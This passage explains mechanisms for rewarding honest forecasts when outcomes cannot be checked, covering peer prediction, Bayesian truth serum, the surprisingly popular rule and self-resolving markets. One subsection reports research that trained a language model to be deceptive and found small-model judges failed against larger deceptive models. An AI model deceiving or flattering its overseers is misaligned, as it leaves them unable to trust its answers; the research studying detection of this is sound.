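
| What the forecasters do | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Everyone reports honestly | −0.68 |
| One person lies and the others are honest | −0.73 for the liar |
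| Everyone always says "low" | −0.54 |
| One person says "high" and the others always say "low" | −0.87 for the person who says "high" |

No forecaster gains by deviating alone, so this is also an equilibrium. It is called "uninformative" because the reports don't depend on what anyone knows. It pays forecasters more than honest reporting does, and they don't have to read anything.

The problem in this example is common. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) write in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that honesty is typically not the best-paid equilibrium of peer prediction. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) cite in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* a 2005 proof by Jurca and Faltings for two forecasters and a single yes-or-no question. The proof shows that any scheme that asks only for the forecasters' signals and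 makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

Miller and colleagues suggest two defences against collusion. The first is to choose reference forecasters at random after the reports are in. This makes secret deals harder, but agreeing to always say "low" works whichever forecasters the organiser chooses. The second is to fund each forecaster's score from another's, so that the total paid out is fixed and collusion can't make everyone richer. But if everyone says "low", the forecasters share the same total as before and avoid doing the research.

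### An experiment with Halloween sweets

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) recruited nearly 2,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to find out which equilibrium people choose. The workers played children collecting sweets at a house that was equally likely to be one of two types. Each child got either M&M's or gummy bears, and the probability of getting M&M's was 20% at one type of house and 70% at the other. A clown then asked the children what they had received and paid them according to their claims. The instructions made clear that a player could claim either sweet.

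Gao and colleagues used Jurca and Faltings' version of peer prediction, which includes the original method as a special case, and tried four payment schemes in about 100 games each. Players stayed in groups of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of the others' claims after each round. Each player received $1 plus her average reward per round.

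| Payment scheme | Average reward if all are honest | Reward if all make the same claim | Games that settled on an uninformative equilibrium of fixed claims | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, "M&M's" pays best | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | About 46% on M&M's | 5% or fewer |
| Three players, both claims pay equally | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
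| Four players, identical claims are not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5%, with three players against one | None |
| Four players, identical claims pay badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% | None |

In the second scheme, players had to choose between two equally profitable claims. They tended to settle on gummy bears, the slightly more common sweet, and some said afterwards that they had done so deliberately. Forecasters asked about a rare disaster would have an even more obvious answer to settle on.

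The last two schemes removed the reward for making identical claims, but this didn't make players honest. Many seemed to choose at random or kept changing their approach. Under the fourth scheme, players earned an average of $0.57, more than if everyone had been honest.

Players in a fifth group each played alone and earned a flat 90 cents a round, whatever they claimed. Two-thirds of them were honest throughout, compared with only 15% to 20% of players under the first, third and fourth schemes. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when being honest takes no more effort than being strategic, because it prompts people to look for profitable lies.

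A forecaster's situation differs from the players' in ways that could help or hurt. The players could see their sweet without effort, but a forecaster has to do research to get her signal, and a flat fee gives her no reason to do it. The players also had many rounds to learn each other's habits, while someone asked once about the year 2100 has none. Members of the fifth group had neither companions nor peer prediction, so that group differed from the others in two ways.

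Other results are more encouraging. Shnayder and colleagues mention a 2014 study in which uninformative equilibria didn't seem to be a problem, perhaps because people had many possible answers and found it harder to settle on one. *Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014) compared peer prediction with prediction markets on an online platform and found that peer prediction could perform about as well.

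### Comparing answers across questions

According to *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), an organiser who doesn't know the common prior can either ask forecasters to predict each other's answers, as the Bayesian truth serum does, or ask them many similar questions. Asking many similar questions also helps with uninformative equilibria, because people who always say "low" agree even when they are answering different questions.

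Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, built a payment on this idea. Suppose Ann and Ben both answer question 1. Ann also answers question 2, and Ben also answers question 3. Ann earns a point if they agree on question 1 but loses a point if her answer to question 2 matches his answer to question 3. With the signals from the earlier example, she can expect:

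- 1 − 1 = 0 if both always say "low"
- 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08 if both are honest
- 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 if Ben is honest and she tosses a coin
- 0.42 − 0.50 = −0.08 if Ben is honest and she reverses her answers

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more, although forecasters earn the same if they all reverse their answers. They also show that honesty becomes essentially the only equilibrium if each question has even a small chance of going to someone who is always honest and usually right. The organiser doesn't need to know who that person is.

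Their method works only for yes-or-no questions, and it assumes that people who do the research are right at least half the time. The reward for research also shrinks when nearly all the questions have the same answer. If only 1% of the risks are high, Ann's expected reward for honesty falls from 0.08 to about 0.003. To cover $100 of research on each question, the organiser would have to pay about $31,600 per point instead of $1,250.

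Shnayder and colleagues extended the method to questions with more than two answers. If the choices are "low", "medium" and "high", a forecaster who sees "medium" may think a colleague is more likely than usual to say "high", as well as more likely to say "medium". The organiser therefore counts a pair of answers as agreement if they occur together on the same question more often than chance would predict. In the two-answer example, "high" and "high" counts as agreement because both forecasters see "high" 29% of the time, compared with 25% if their signals were unrelated.

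If the person scoring the reports knows which pairs of answers to count as agreeing, two forecasters and three questions are enough. Honesty then pays at least as much as any other strategy, and strictly more than ignoring the signal, but some lies may pay equally well. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) shows that honesty is strictly best if no two answers count as agreeing with exactly the same set of answers. If "medium" and "high" do, someone who saw "high" loses nothing by saying "medium".

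An organiser who doesn't know the pairs can estimate them from the reports, but then he needs many questions and gets only an approximate guarantee. To halve the permitted error, he needs about four times as many. Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, avoids this with a payment based on a determinant, a number calculated from a table of how often each pair of answers occurs. For two honest forecasters in the example, the determinant is

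(chance both say "high" × chance both say "low") − (chance only Ann says "high" × chance only Ben does)

= 0.29 × 0.29 − 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.04.

Ann's expected payment is proportional to the square of the determinant, 0.0016. If either Ann or Ben ignores the signal, the determinant is zero. If Ann says "low" after a fifth of her "high" signals, the determinant shrinks by 20% and her expected payment falls by 36%. No pattern of lying can increase her expected payment, whatever Ben does. The organiser can estimate the square without bias from four yes-or-no questions. In general, this takes twice as many questions as each question has possible answers.

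| Method | What it guarantees | Similar questions needed | What the organiser must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | Honest effort is an equilibrium, and none pays more | 3 in total, 2 per person | That signals are right more often than wrong |
| Shnayder and colleagues, known pairs | Nothing pays more than honesty, and ignoring signals pays less | 3 in total, 2 per person | Which answers tend to occur together |
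| Shnayder and colleagues, estimated pairs | The same, approximately | Many | Nothing about the signals |
| Kong | Honesty is a best choice whatever others do | 4 for yes-or-no questions | Nothing about the signals |

Kong's guarantee is the strongest for honesty, but it doesn't ensure that anyone does research. If Ben always says "low", Ann earns zero whatever she does, so she gains nothing by lying or by doing research. Kong acknowledges that no payment of this kind can reward effort when nobody else makes any. The reward also shrinks faster for rare risks. When 1% of the risks are high, the square of the determinant is about 640 times smaller than when half of them are. Kong later developed a wider family of such payments, partly to give better incentives for effort (*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, 2026).

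All these methods require the questions to look alike before anyone does research. Questions about asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war don't meet this requirement, because forecasters already expect different answers. Without doing research, forecasters could agree to say "high" whenever a question's title has an even number of words and "low" otherwise. If half the titles have an even number, their reports always match on shared questions and match half the time on different ones. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, each forecaster would earn 0.5 points, more than six times the reward for honest research. Kong's payment would rise from 0.0016 for honest research to 0.0625.

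Forecasters can get the same result without conspiring if they all repeat one well-known report on each risk. Shnayder and colleagues cite a proposal to discourage such shortcuts by checking a random sample of answers against the truth, but an organiser can't do this if none of the questions will resolve in time.

### Tests on language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. A separate model, called the "expert", estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading another participant's answer. The second participant's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability.

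This score handles uninformative equilibria differently. If every participant always says "low" and the expert expects this, one answer doesn't help the expert predict the next, so everyone scores zero. With the earlier 70% signals, honest answers would score about 0.013 on average. Qiu and colleagues prove that with a common prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher score. If priors differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium, provided there are enough participants and experts, and their priors come from the same population and don't differ too widely.

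One experiment started with a model of 8 billion parameters that malicious training had made less truthful. Training it on 120,000 pairs of answers, in which one answer had a higher peer prediction score than the other, restored most of the lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. The common practice of asking one model to judge another's answers did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked when they were more than 100 times the expert's size.

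These results suggest that truthful answers help to predict other answers even when the expert is weak. They provide less evidence about whether self-interested forecasters would remain honest, because the model learned from a fixed set of scored answers and could not settle on a shared lie with other models over repeated rounds, as the Mechanical Turk players did.

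## Bayesian truth serum: rewarding answers that are more common than predicted

When questions are too different to compare answers across them, an organiser can ask every forecaster to answer a single question and predict how the others will answer it. Drazen Prelec proposed the "Bayesian truth serum", a way to score such answers, in the journal *Science* in 2004. Forecasters earn the most for an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted.

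### The formula

Each respondent chooses one answer from a list and predicts what share of respondents will choose each one. If she chooses answer k, her score is

ln(Aₖ / Gₖ) + α × Σⱼ Aⱼ × ln(yⱼ / Aⱼ).

- Aⱼ is the share of respondents who actually chose answer j.
- Gⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer j (with n respondents, the nth root of the n predictions multiplied together).
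- yⱼ is her own prediction for answer j.
- Σⱼ means that the organiser adds up the terms for all the possible answers.
- α is a positive number that the organiser chooses.

The first part is the "information score", which depends on her answer. The second is the "prediction score", a logarithmic scoring rule shifted so that a perfect prediction earns zero.

Suppose 30% of respondents answer "yes" when everyone predicted 20%. The information score is ln(0.3 / 0.2) = 0.41 for "yes" and ln(0.7 / 0.8) = −0.13 for "no". Everyone's prediction score is 0.3 × ln(0.2 / 0.3) + 0.7 × ln(0.8 / 0.7), or −0.03. If α is 1, people who said "yes" get a total of 0.38 and people who said "no" get −0.16. The average over the whole group is zero, as it always is when α is 1, so respondents can't raise the group's total score by agreeing on a lie.

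Information scores depend on the geometric mean of the predictions. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the method to train language models, notes that disagreement among the predictions raises these scores. If everyone says "no", but half the group predicted that 90% would and half predicted 60%, the geometric mean is 73% and everyone gets an information score of 0.31. With α at 1, the prediction scores cancel the information scores on average.

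### Why people expect their own view to be surprisingly common

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) explains the idea with a survey that asks people whether they have ever exaggerated their tax deductions. People who have ("rule benders") tend to think it is more common than people who haven't ("sticklers").

Suppose the truthful answer is "yes" for rule benders and "no" for sticklers. Rule benders expect 20% of respondents to answer "yes", sticklers expect 10%, and both groups know this about each other. A rule bender expects the average prediction for "yes" to be 12%, because she thinks 20% of the group will predict 20% and the rest will predict 10%. She therefore expects "yes" to be more common than predicted, although she knows she is in the minority. A stickler expects 90% to answer "no" and the average prediction for "no" to be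 89%, so he expects "no" to be more common than predicted. Because the scoring rewards answers that are more common than predicted, both do best by telling the truth.

This works only if people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Weaver and Prelec cite a 1977 experiment in which researchers asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". Students who were willing gave higher estimates of how many others would agree than students who refused. Psychologists first called this a "false consensus" effect, but the psychologist Robyn Dawes later argued that it can be rational to learn from a sample of one.

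The same reasoning applies to the earlier peer prediction example, in which a risk is equally likely to be high or low and each forecaster's signal is right 70% of the time. In a large, honest group, forecasters who saw "high" predict that 58% will say "high", and those who saw "low" predict 42%. The actual share saying "high" is 70% if the risk is high and 30% if it is low.

| Her answer | Information score if the risk is high | Information score if the risk is low | What she expects after seeing "high" |
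|---|---|---|---|
| "High" | 0.28 | −0.43 | 0.07 |
| "Low" | −0.43 | 0.28 | −0.22 |

The organiser can calculate these scores without knowing the 50% prior or the 70% accuracy. Peer prediction failed when the organiser assumed a prior of 50% but the forecasters' prior was 10%. With Bayesian truth serum, if all the forecasters share the 10% prior, one who sees "high" still expects a better score for saying "high" (0.05) than for saying "low" (−0.11).

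He doesn't need to know the common prior. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that a respondent's answer and prediction together imply it. With the 10% prior, forecasters who saw "high" predict that 38.2% will say "high", and forecasters who saw "low" predict 31.8%. These predictions are consistent only if each forecaster started with a 34% chance of seeing "high".

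### The logarithmic score inside the formula

The information score works because, in a large group, it is equivalent to a logarithmic score. Each of a respondent's colleagues gives some probability to the true level of risk, and would revise it if he also learned the signal she reports. Her information score is the resulting increase in the logarithm of that probability, averaged over all her colleagues.

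If the risk is high, a colleague who saw "high" assigns that a 70% probability, and a second "high" signal would raise this to 84%. For a colleague who saw "low", a "high" signal would raise it from 30% to 50%. The logarithms of these probabilities rise by 0.19 and 0.51. Since 70% of her colleagues saw "high", the average rise is 0.28, which is the score for "high" in the table.

She therefore wants to report the signal that would move her colleagues' beliefs closest to the truth. Because the logarithmic rule is strictly proper, she expects the signal she actually saw to do this best. The organiser never observes the level of risk, but he can calculate the score because the risk affects how many people report each signal.

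Uninformative equilibria still exist. For example, if everyone says "low" and predicts that everyone will, all scores are zero. But according to *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016), the average information score is higher when everyone is honest than in any other equilibrium. If α is below 1, the prediction scores cancel only part of this advantage, so honesty also gives the highest average total score.

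### Where the proof fails

The proof assumes that respondents share a common prior. A pessimist whose honest answer is "high" might instead think her colleagues overestimate how many people agree with her. If she expects 10% of them to say "high" but thinks they will predict 30%, she expects to score ln(0.1 / 0.3) = −1.10 for answering "high" and ln(0.9 / 0.7) = 0.25 for answering "low", so she says "low". Weaver and Prelec doubt that people even have a prior, meaning a belief they held before forming their own opinion.

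Bayesian truth serum also assumes that people who give the same answer have the same information. Suppose a forecaster finds an error in a well-known study that suggested a risk was high, but other evidence convinces her that the risk is high anyway. She expects colleagues who notice the error to say "low", and colleagues who miss it to overestimate how many people will say "high". If she expects 20% to say "high" and the group to predict 30%, she can expect a better score for saying "low", even though she believes the risk is high. Weaver and Prelec note that, in practice, predictions vary considerably among people who give the same answer.

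The forecasters' signals must be independent given the true level of risk. But a forecaster who saw "low" may know that many of her colleagues have read the same mistaken report. If she expects 60% of them to say "high" and the group to predict that only 45% will, she earns more by saying "high" too.

Public information can remove the incentive even if all of these conditions hold. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* mentions this as one of two limits that Prelec himself identified. If a reliable poll has shown that 30% of people say "high", everyone predicts 30%, whatever their own opinion. Both answers are then exactly as common as predicted, so both have an information score of zero.

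The group must also be large. Witkowski and Parkes (2014) illustrate this in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* by applying Prelec's formula for finite groups to three people. Someone who sees "high" thinks each of the other two has a 76% chance of having seen it too.

| Size of group | Expected score for honesty | Expected score for lying |
|---|---|---|
| Three | −0.45 | 0.30 |
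| Very large | 0.19 | −0.24 |

With three people, the formula leaves out the respondent and one colleague, so it calculates the share who said "high" from a single answer. An adjustment to avoid zeros makes that share two-thirds if the answer is "high" and one-third if it isn't. Both are below the predicted 76%, so "high" looks surprisingly rare either way. The number of people needed to avoid this depends on their prior, which the organiser doesn't know.

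### A version for three people

Witkowski and Parkes designed a version for yes-or-no questions that works with any group of at least three. The organiser scores Ann with the help of Ben's prediction and Carol's answer:

1. He starts with Ben's prediction of the share who will say "high".
2. If Ann says "high", he raises that prediction by its distance from 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. If she says "low", he lowers it by the same amount.
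3. He pays Ann the Brier payment for the adjusted prediction, using Carol's answer as the outcome.
4. He adds the Brier payment for Ann's own prediction, again using Carol's answer.

For instance, if Ben predicts 34%, Ann's answer changes that to either 68% or 0%. In the example above, after seeing "high", she expects a score of 0.79 from step 3 if she answers honestly and 0.66 if she lies.

This works because, under the Brier payment, the expected loss from a false report depends only on the report's distance from the forecaster's belief. Ann therefore wants the adjusted prediction to be as close as possible to what she would believe if she knew both her own signal and Ben's. That belief is always above Ben's prediction if she saw "high" and always below it if she saw "low". Under the logarithmic score, the expected loss doesn't depend on distance alone.

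Every total score is between 0 and 2, so nobody owes money, whereas under Prelec's formula someone who predicts 0% or 100% can score minus infinity. Radanovic and Faltings study questions with more than two answers in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*. The version for three respondents still needs a common prior. Witkowski and Parkes have another version that doesn't, but the organiser must question people before and after they receive their signals.

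### Experiments with invented names

Since the conditions of the proof rarely hold exactly, Weaver and Prelec tested whether the score works anyway. They asked people which names, products and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented, so anyone who claimed to recognise those was lying, careless or mistaken.

In the first experiment, 133 people answered questions about 72 items. The truth-serum groups learned that their top-scoring third would win $25. In the other groups, a random third won $25. Some participants also got 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to lie. The second experiment had 117 participants and 60 items. It paid 25 cents for each claim of recognition and showed participants their earnings after every answer.

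| Group | First experiment: real items recognised | First experiment: invented items "recognised" | Second experiment: real items recognised | Second experiment: invented items "recognised" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 58% | 20% | 58% | 24% |
| Paid for each claim | 71% | 42% | 77% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 57% | 14% | 54% | 13% |
| Truth serum and paid for each claim | 57% | 14% | 56% | 16% |

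Participants given the truth serum in the first experiment also spent longer on the survey (7 minutes 23 seconds, compared with 6 minutes 28 seconds), so they may have been more careful as well as more honest.

In the first experiment's truth-serum group, the scores penalised false claims, even though Weaver and Prelec didn't use the list of invented items to calculate them. Claiming to recognise an invented item earned an average information score of −0.99, and denying it earned 0.34. But the formula can reward lying in a group where many people lie. When Weaver and Prelec calculated scores for people who were paid only for each item they claimed to recognise, claiming to recognise an invented item earned 0.23 and denying it earned 0.08.

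Participants might also have become more honest just because the instructions told them that honesty paid. In a third experiment, 27 people saw their payments but got no explanation and no request to be honest. They claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on, and by the last quarter significantly fewer than the second experiment's no-incentive group. A fourth experiment, with 70 people, compared the truth serum with a signed oath to tell the truth. Both groups also earned 15 cents for each item they claimed to recognise. People who had signed the oath claimed to recognise 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% under the truth serum.

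The fifth experiment asked people to vote on whether everyone in the study should donate $4 to the US National Endowment for the Arts. When the vote was binding, 44% were in favour. When it was hypothetical, 76% were in favour without the truth serum and 47% with it. Weaver and Prelec also cite a 2010 study by Barrage and Lee in which the truth serum reduced this kind of exaggeration but did not eliminate it. Later applications in other fields have had mixed results.

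### Asking psychologists about bad research practices

Another experiment asked about behaviour that people might want to hide. Researchers e-mailed 5,964 psychologists at major US universities and asked whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices. Because the 2,155 respondents were anonymous, the researchers couldn't pay them according to their scores and promised to donate to charity instead. They told one group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were, as measured by the truth serum.

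| Practice | Admitted without the truth serum | Admitted with the truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to report everything the study measured | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Claiming to have predicted an unexpected finding | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

After a correction for testing ten practices, the differences for early stopping and unexpected findings were statistically significant, but the difference for falsifying data was not. More admissions probably mean more honesty, since few people would falsely confess to bad research, but nobody knows the true rates. The respondents didn't see the formula or their scores as they answered, so the researchers' claim that honesty would raise the donation may have increased admissions regardless of how the formula worked.

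### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

The truth serum gives people a reason to say what they believe, but it doesn't identify the correct answer. In the donation vote, "yes" was more common than people predicted and had an information score of 0.35, compared with −0.10 for "no", but this doesn't mean that people ought to have donated.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) applies the same comparison to questions with a correct answer. Its "surprisingly popular" rule selects the answer that gets more votes than respondents predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most respondents wrongly said "yes". They expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said "no" expected to be in the minority. "No" therefore got more votes than predicted, so the rule selected it.

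Votes and confidence alone can't always identify the right answer, even when everyone reasons perfectly. Prelec and colleagues prove this with a model of two questions, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is).

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
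| Confidence of "no" voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the "yes" share | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer, which is correct | No | Yes |

An organiser who saw only the first three rows couldn't tell the questions apart. Forecasting platforms that collect probabilities but don't ask forecasters what others will say have the same problem.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, which covered state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists classified as benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 items where they also measured confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. It made 48% fewer errors than majority voting on state capitals, but only 14% fewer on general knowledge.

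The art results are the most relevant to rare disasters. Since few artworks sell for more than $30,000, people who are unsure guess a lower price. When an artwork was worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of saying it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel got this right only 10% of the time. Each voter had already allowed for the rarity of expensive art, so a majority vote counted the same fact many times. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by calling an artwork expensive if about 25% of the panel said so. If forecasters all start out knowing that disasters are rare, combining their forecasts could hide evidence of an unusual danger in the same way.

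The rule doesn't make people honest. Someone who wants "yes" to win can predict that few people will say "yes", which makes the actual share look surprisingly high. Prelec and colleagues suggest using the truth serum to discourage this.

### From recognition to forecasting

Forecasting may take research, unlike recognising a name. In the 70% example, with α at 1, research raises a forecaster's expected total score by about 0.16 points, so the organiser would have to pay about $640 per point to cover $100 of work. If the prior probability that the risk is high is 1% instead of 50%, research adds only about 0.006 points, and the organiser would have to pay more than $16,000 per point.

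People can answer honestly and still be wrong. Even with the truth serum, 43% of participants in the second experiment said they recognised *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy*, a film that Weaver and Prelec had made up. The two real *Sister Act* films probably misled them. Forecasters who all rely on the same bad argument could likewise be honest, score well and be wrong. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can't do better than the available evidence. For a question about global warming, they suggest asking what is more likely "given current evidence", rather than just whether it will happen.

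The truth serum also requires a list of possible answers, as *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* notes, so an organiser who wants probabilities must divide them into ranges. If one range is "1% to 10%", forecasters who believe 1.1% and 9% give the same answer for very different reasons, which breaks a condition of the proof. Narrower ranges reduce this problem, but forecasters have more shares to predict, and fewer people choose each answer.

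Forecasting platforms often display the crowd's current forecast. This helps forecasters learn from each other, but it also lets them see what others are likely to say, which weakens the incentive to be honest. An organiser who uses the truth serum should keep forecasts secret until everyone has answered, though forecasters can still look at surveys that other people have already published.

The surprisingly popular rule becomes unreliable when almost everyone gives the same answer. If 3 out of 100 forecasters say a disaster is more likely than not, and the group predicted that only 1 would, the rule selects "yes" because of two unexpected votes. Those three people may know something important, or the group may just be bad at predicting small shares. In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, participants made predictions in steps of ten percentage points, which is too coarse to tell 1% from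 3%.

Researchers can test the method on forecasts that resolve soon. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* page lists political events among its applications, in a project funded by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Success on short-term forecasts would show that the forecasters' shared evidence was good enough for events a few months away, but their evidence about the next fifty years may be much worse.

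## Paying on a later, better-informed forecast instead of the outcome

Bayesian truth serum asks forecasters to choose an answer from a list. An organiser who wants probabilities can ask for them directly and pay each forecaster by scoring her probability against someone else's. If that person knows no more than she does, she may gain by guessing what he will say or by misleading him, but she has little to gain from either if he has seen much more evidence.

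### A market that settles on its own last forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use this idea to run a market that never needs the outcome:

1. The organiser announces a starting probability, such as 50%.
2. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, combines them with her own private signal and reports a new probability. She takes part only once.
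3. After each report, the organiser ends the market with a fixed probability, such as 4%.
4. When the market ends, the last few forecasters get a flat fee. The organiser pays everyone else by how much closer they brought the forecast to the final one.

He measures closeness by the "negative cross-entropy" between two forecasts. This is the logarithmic score a forecaster would get for each answer, weighted by the probability that the final forecast gives to that answer. She receives her own score minus the score of the forecast before hers. If r is her report, m the previous forecast and f the final one, she gets

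f × ln(r / m) + (1 − f) × ln((1 − r) / (1 − m)).

In the earlier example, a risk is equally likely to be high or low, and private signals are right 70% of the time. Ann, Ben and Carol report in turn, the market happens to end after Carol, and only the last forecaster gets the flat fee.

| Forecaster | Private signal | Reported chance that the risk is high | Payment in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | "High" | 70% | 0.082 |
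| Ben | "High" | 84.5% | −0.066 |
| Carol | "Low" | 70% | Flat fee |

Ben loses points even though he reported honestly, because Carol's signal happened to contradict his. Before she reported, he had a 64% chance of gaining 0.126 points and a 36% chance of losing 0.066, so his expected gain was 0.057. He would have earned nothing by repeating Ann's 70%.

If Ann is honest, later forecasters start from her belief and add evidence that she can't predict, so she expects the final forecast to average 70%, her own belief. Her expected payment is therefore the same as if the organiser scored her on the real outcome with the logarithmic rule. In the peer prediction example, replacing the outcome with one colleague's report cut the value of research from $40 to $6.40. Here research keeps its full value, as long as the later forecasters are honest and do their own research.

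### Why the last forecaster must know more

Ann's report also influences the final forecast, so she might gain by misleading later forecasters. Suppose she saw "high" but reports 30%, as if she had seen "low", and they believe her.

| Signals the final forecaster has that Ann can't see | Final forecast Ann expects if she lies | Points she expects if she lies |
|---|---|---|
| One | 35.5% | 0.036 |
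| Two | 40.0% | −0.003 |
| Enough to know the answer | 70% | −0.257 |

She earns 0.082 in every row if she reports honestly. With only one later signal, lying moves the final forecast most of the way toward her false report. As evidence accumulates, the final forecast approaches the truth whatever she reported.

In this example one later signal is enough to keep her honest, but that isn't always true. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a forecaster whose evidence can lead her only to a forecast of 49% or 99%. In their case it leads her to 49%, and the next forecaster knows almost nothing beyond what she reports. If the organiser pays her the cross-entropy score alone, she gets about −0.69 for truthfully reporting 49% and −0.055 for claiming 99%, because the score is higher when two people agree on a confident forecast than on an uncertain one. If the final forecaster knew the answer, claiming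 99% would earn her −2.35 on average.

They prove that the gap between a forecaster's belief and the final forecast she expects shrinks towards zero as the final forecaster gains independent signals. By their worst-case formula, a gap of at most one percentage point is guaranteed after 11 further signals if each is right 90% of the time, 45 if each is right 70% of the time, and 149 if each is right 60% of the time. A second formula guarantees that honesty is strictly best after six further signals if each is right 70% of the time.

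The organiser therefore gives the flat fee to the last six forecasters, who have too few people after them to be scored. If they knew they were the last six, they would have no financial reason to do research or tell the truth, so he ends the market at a random point. To score about 20 people, he can end it with probability 1/26 after each report. Each forecaster then has a 79% chance of being followed by at least six others, in which case her score counts.

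### What the equilibrium requires

Under these rules, honest reporting is a "perfect Bayesian equilibrium". Each forecaster does best by reporting her belief if she thinks that earlier forecasters were honest and later ones will be. The proof makes five assumptions:

- Forecasters reason perfectly, care only about expected payment, and know this about each other.
- They share a common prior.
- Different signals lead to different beliefs, so later forecasters can work out what someone saw from her report.
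- Signals are independent once the answer is given.
- No signal is too weak to add information, and none is close to conclusive.

Ordinary prediction markets need most of these too, but a trader there who distrusts everyone else can still wait for the outcome and be paid if she is right, which she can't do in a self-resolving market. Suppose the others started at 50% but Ann started at 10%, and a "high" signal raised her estimate to 21%. If one more forecaster follows, she expects 0.025 points for reporting 70%, which would reveal her signal, and 0.093 for reporting 30%, which would hide it.

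In *Carroll Mechanisms*, Brown and McCormick (2026) were designing a market in which people debate linked claims. They needed a price for how relevant one claim is to another, which no future event will reveal. The only possible solution they found was a self-resolving market, but they concluded that such markets guarantee truthful reporting only when participants share a common prior. They thought the markets might still be useful without that guarantee.

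Independence is just as doubtful. If 45 forecasters have all read the same report, the last forecaster has much less evidence than the formula assumes. As with the truth serum, someone who knows the report is wrong may gain by agreeing with it.

Uninformative equilibria still exist, but they are less tempting than in the simplest peer prediction scheme, because forecasters who all repeat the starting probability earn zero. A forecaster may still prefer that to doing research if the reward wouldn't justify the effort. If Ann expects everyone else to copy her forecast and do no research, she can also earn 0.64 points by saying 99%, whatever she has seen.

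However many people take part, the organiser's scored payments in a market that starts at 50% can't total more than 0.69 points, because each forecaster is paid only for the change she makes to the forecast. The same limit makes research less rewarding once the forecast has moved far from 50%. To cover $100 of research that yields one signal with 70% accuracy, the organiser must pay about $1,200 per point when the forecast stands at 50%, $2,300 at 84.5%, and $30,000 at 1%.

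### Choosing the reference forecaster

The organiser could pay people sooner by scoring each forecaster against a reference forecaster who comes, say, ten places later. But Srinivasan and colleagues show that when the gap is an even number, this rolling window allows an absurd equilibrium in which forecasters alternate between 0% and 100%. Each one contradicts the person before her but earns an infinite payment because she agrees perfectly with her reference forecaster. Using one final forecast for everybody prevents this. The organiser can also split the forecasters into batches, each with its own reference forecaster.

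Another option is to run two separate markets on the same question and score each against the other. Ann then can't mislead her reference forecaster, who never sees her report, but she has a reason to hedge toward the forecast she expects from him. She believes 70%, but she expects him to say 53% on average if he has only one signal, and 61% if he has six. Each market also has only half of the forecasters' information.

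If the organiser has enough people he trusts, he can have them forecast last. Their honesty gives the forecasters before them a reason to be honest, and so on back to the first forecaster. This is better than asking only the trusted people because they learn from everyone else's forecasts, and strangers with useful information have a reason to reveal it. Srinivasan and colleagues also recommend averaging several reference forecasts, so that one ignorant person doesn't determine everyone's pay.

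### Scoring against the crowd at once

An organiser doesn't have to collect forecasts in sequence. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, take forecasts that people made separately and score them immediately against a "proxy", an estimate of the event's probability. One of their examples is whether humans will have travelled to Mars by 2030. If r is the report and x the proxy, the forecaster gets

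1 − (r − x)².

This is the Brier payment with the proxy x in place of the outcome. It is strictly proper exactly when the proxy is unbiased, meaning that the proxy equals the true probability on average, even if it differs from it on any one question.

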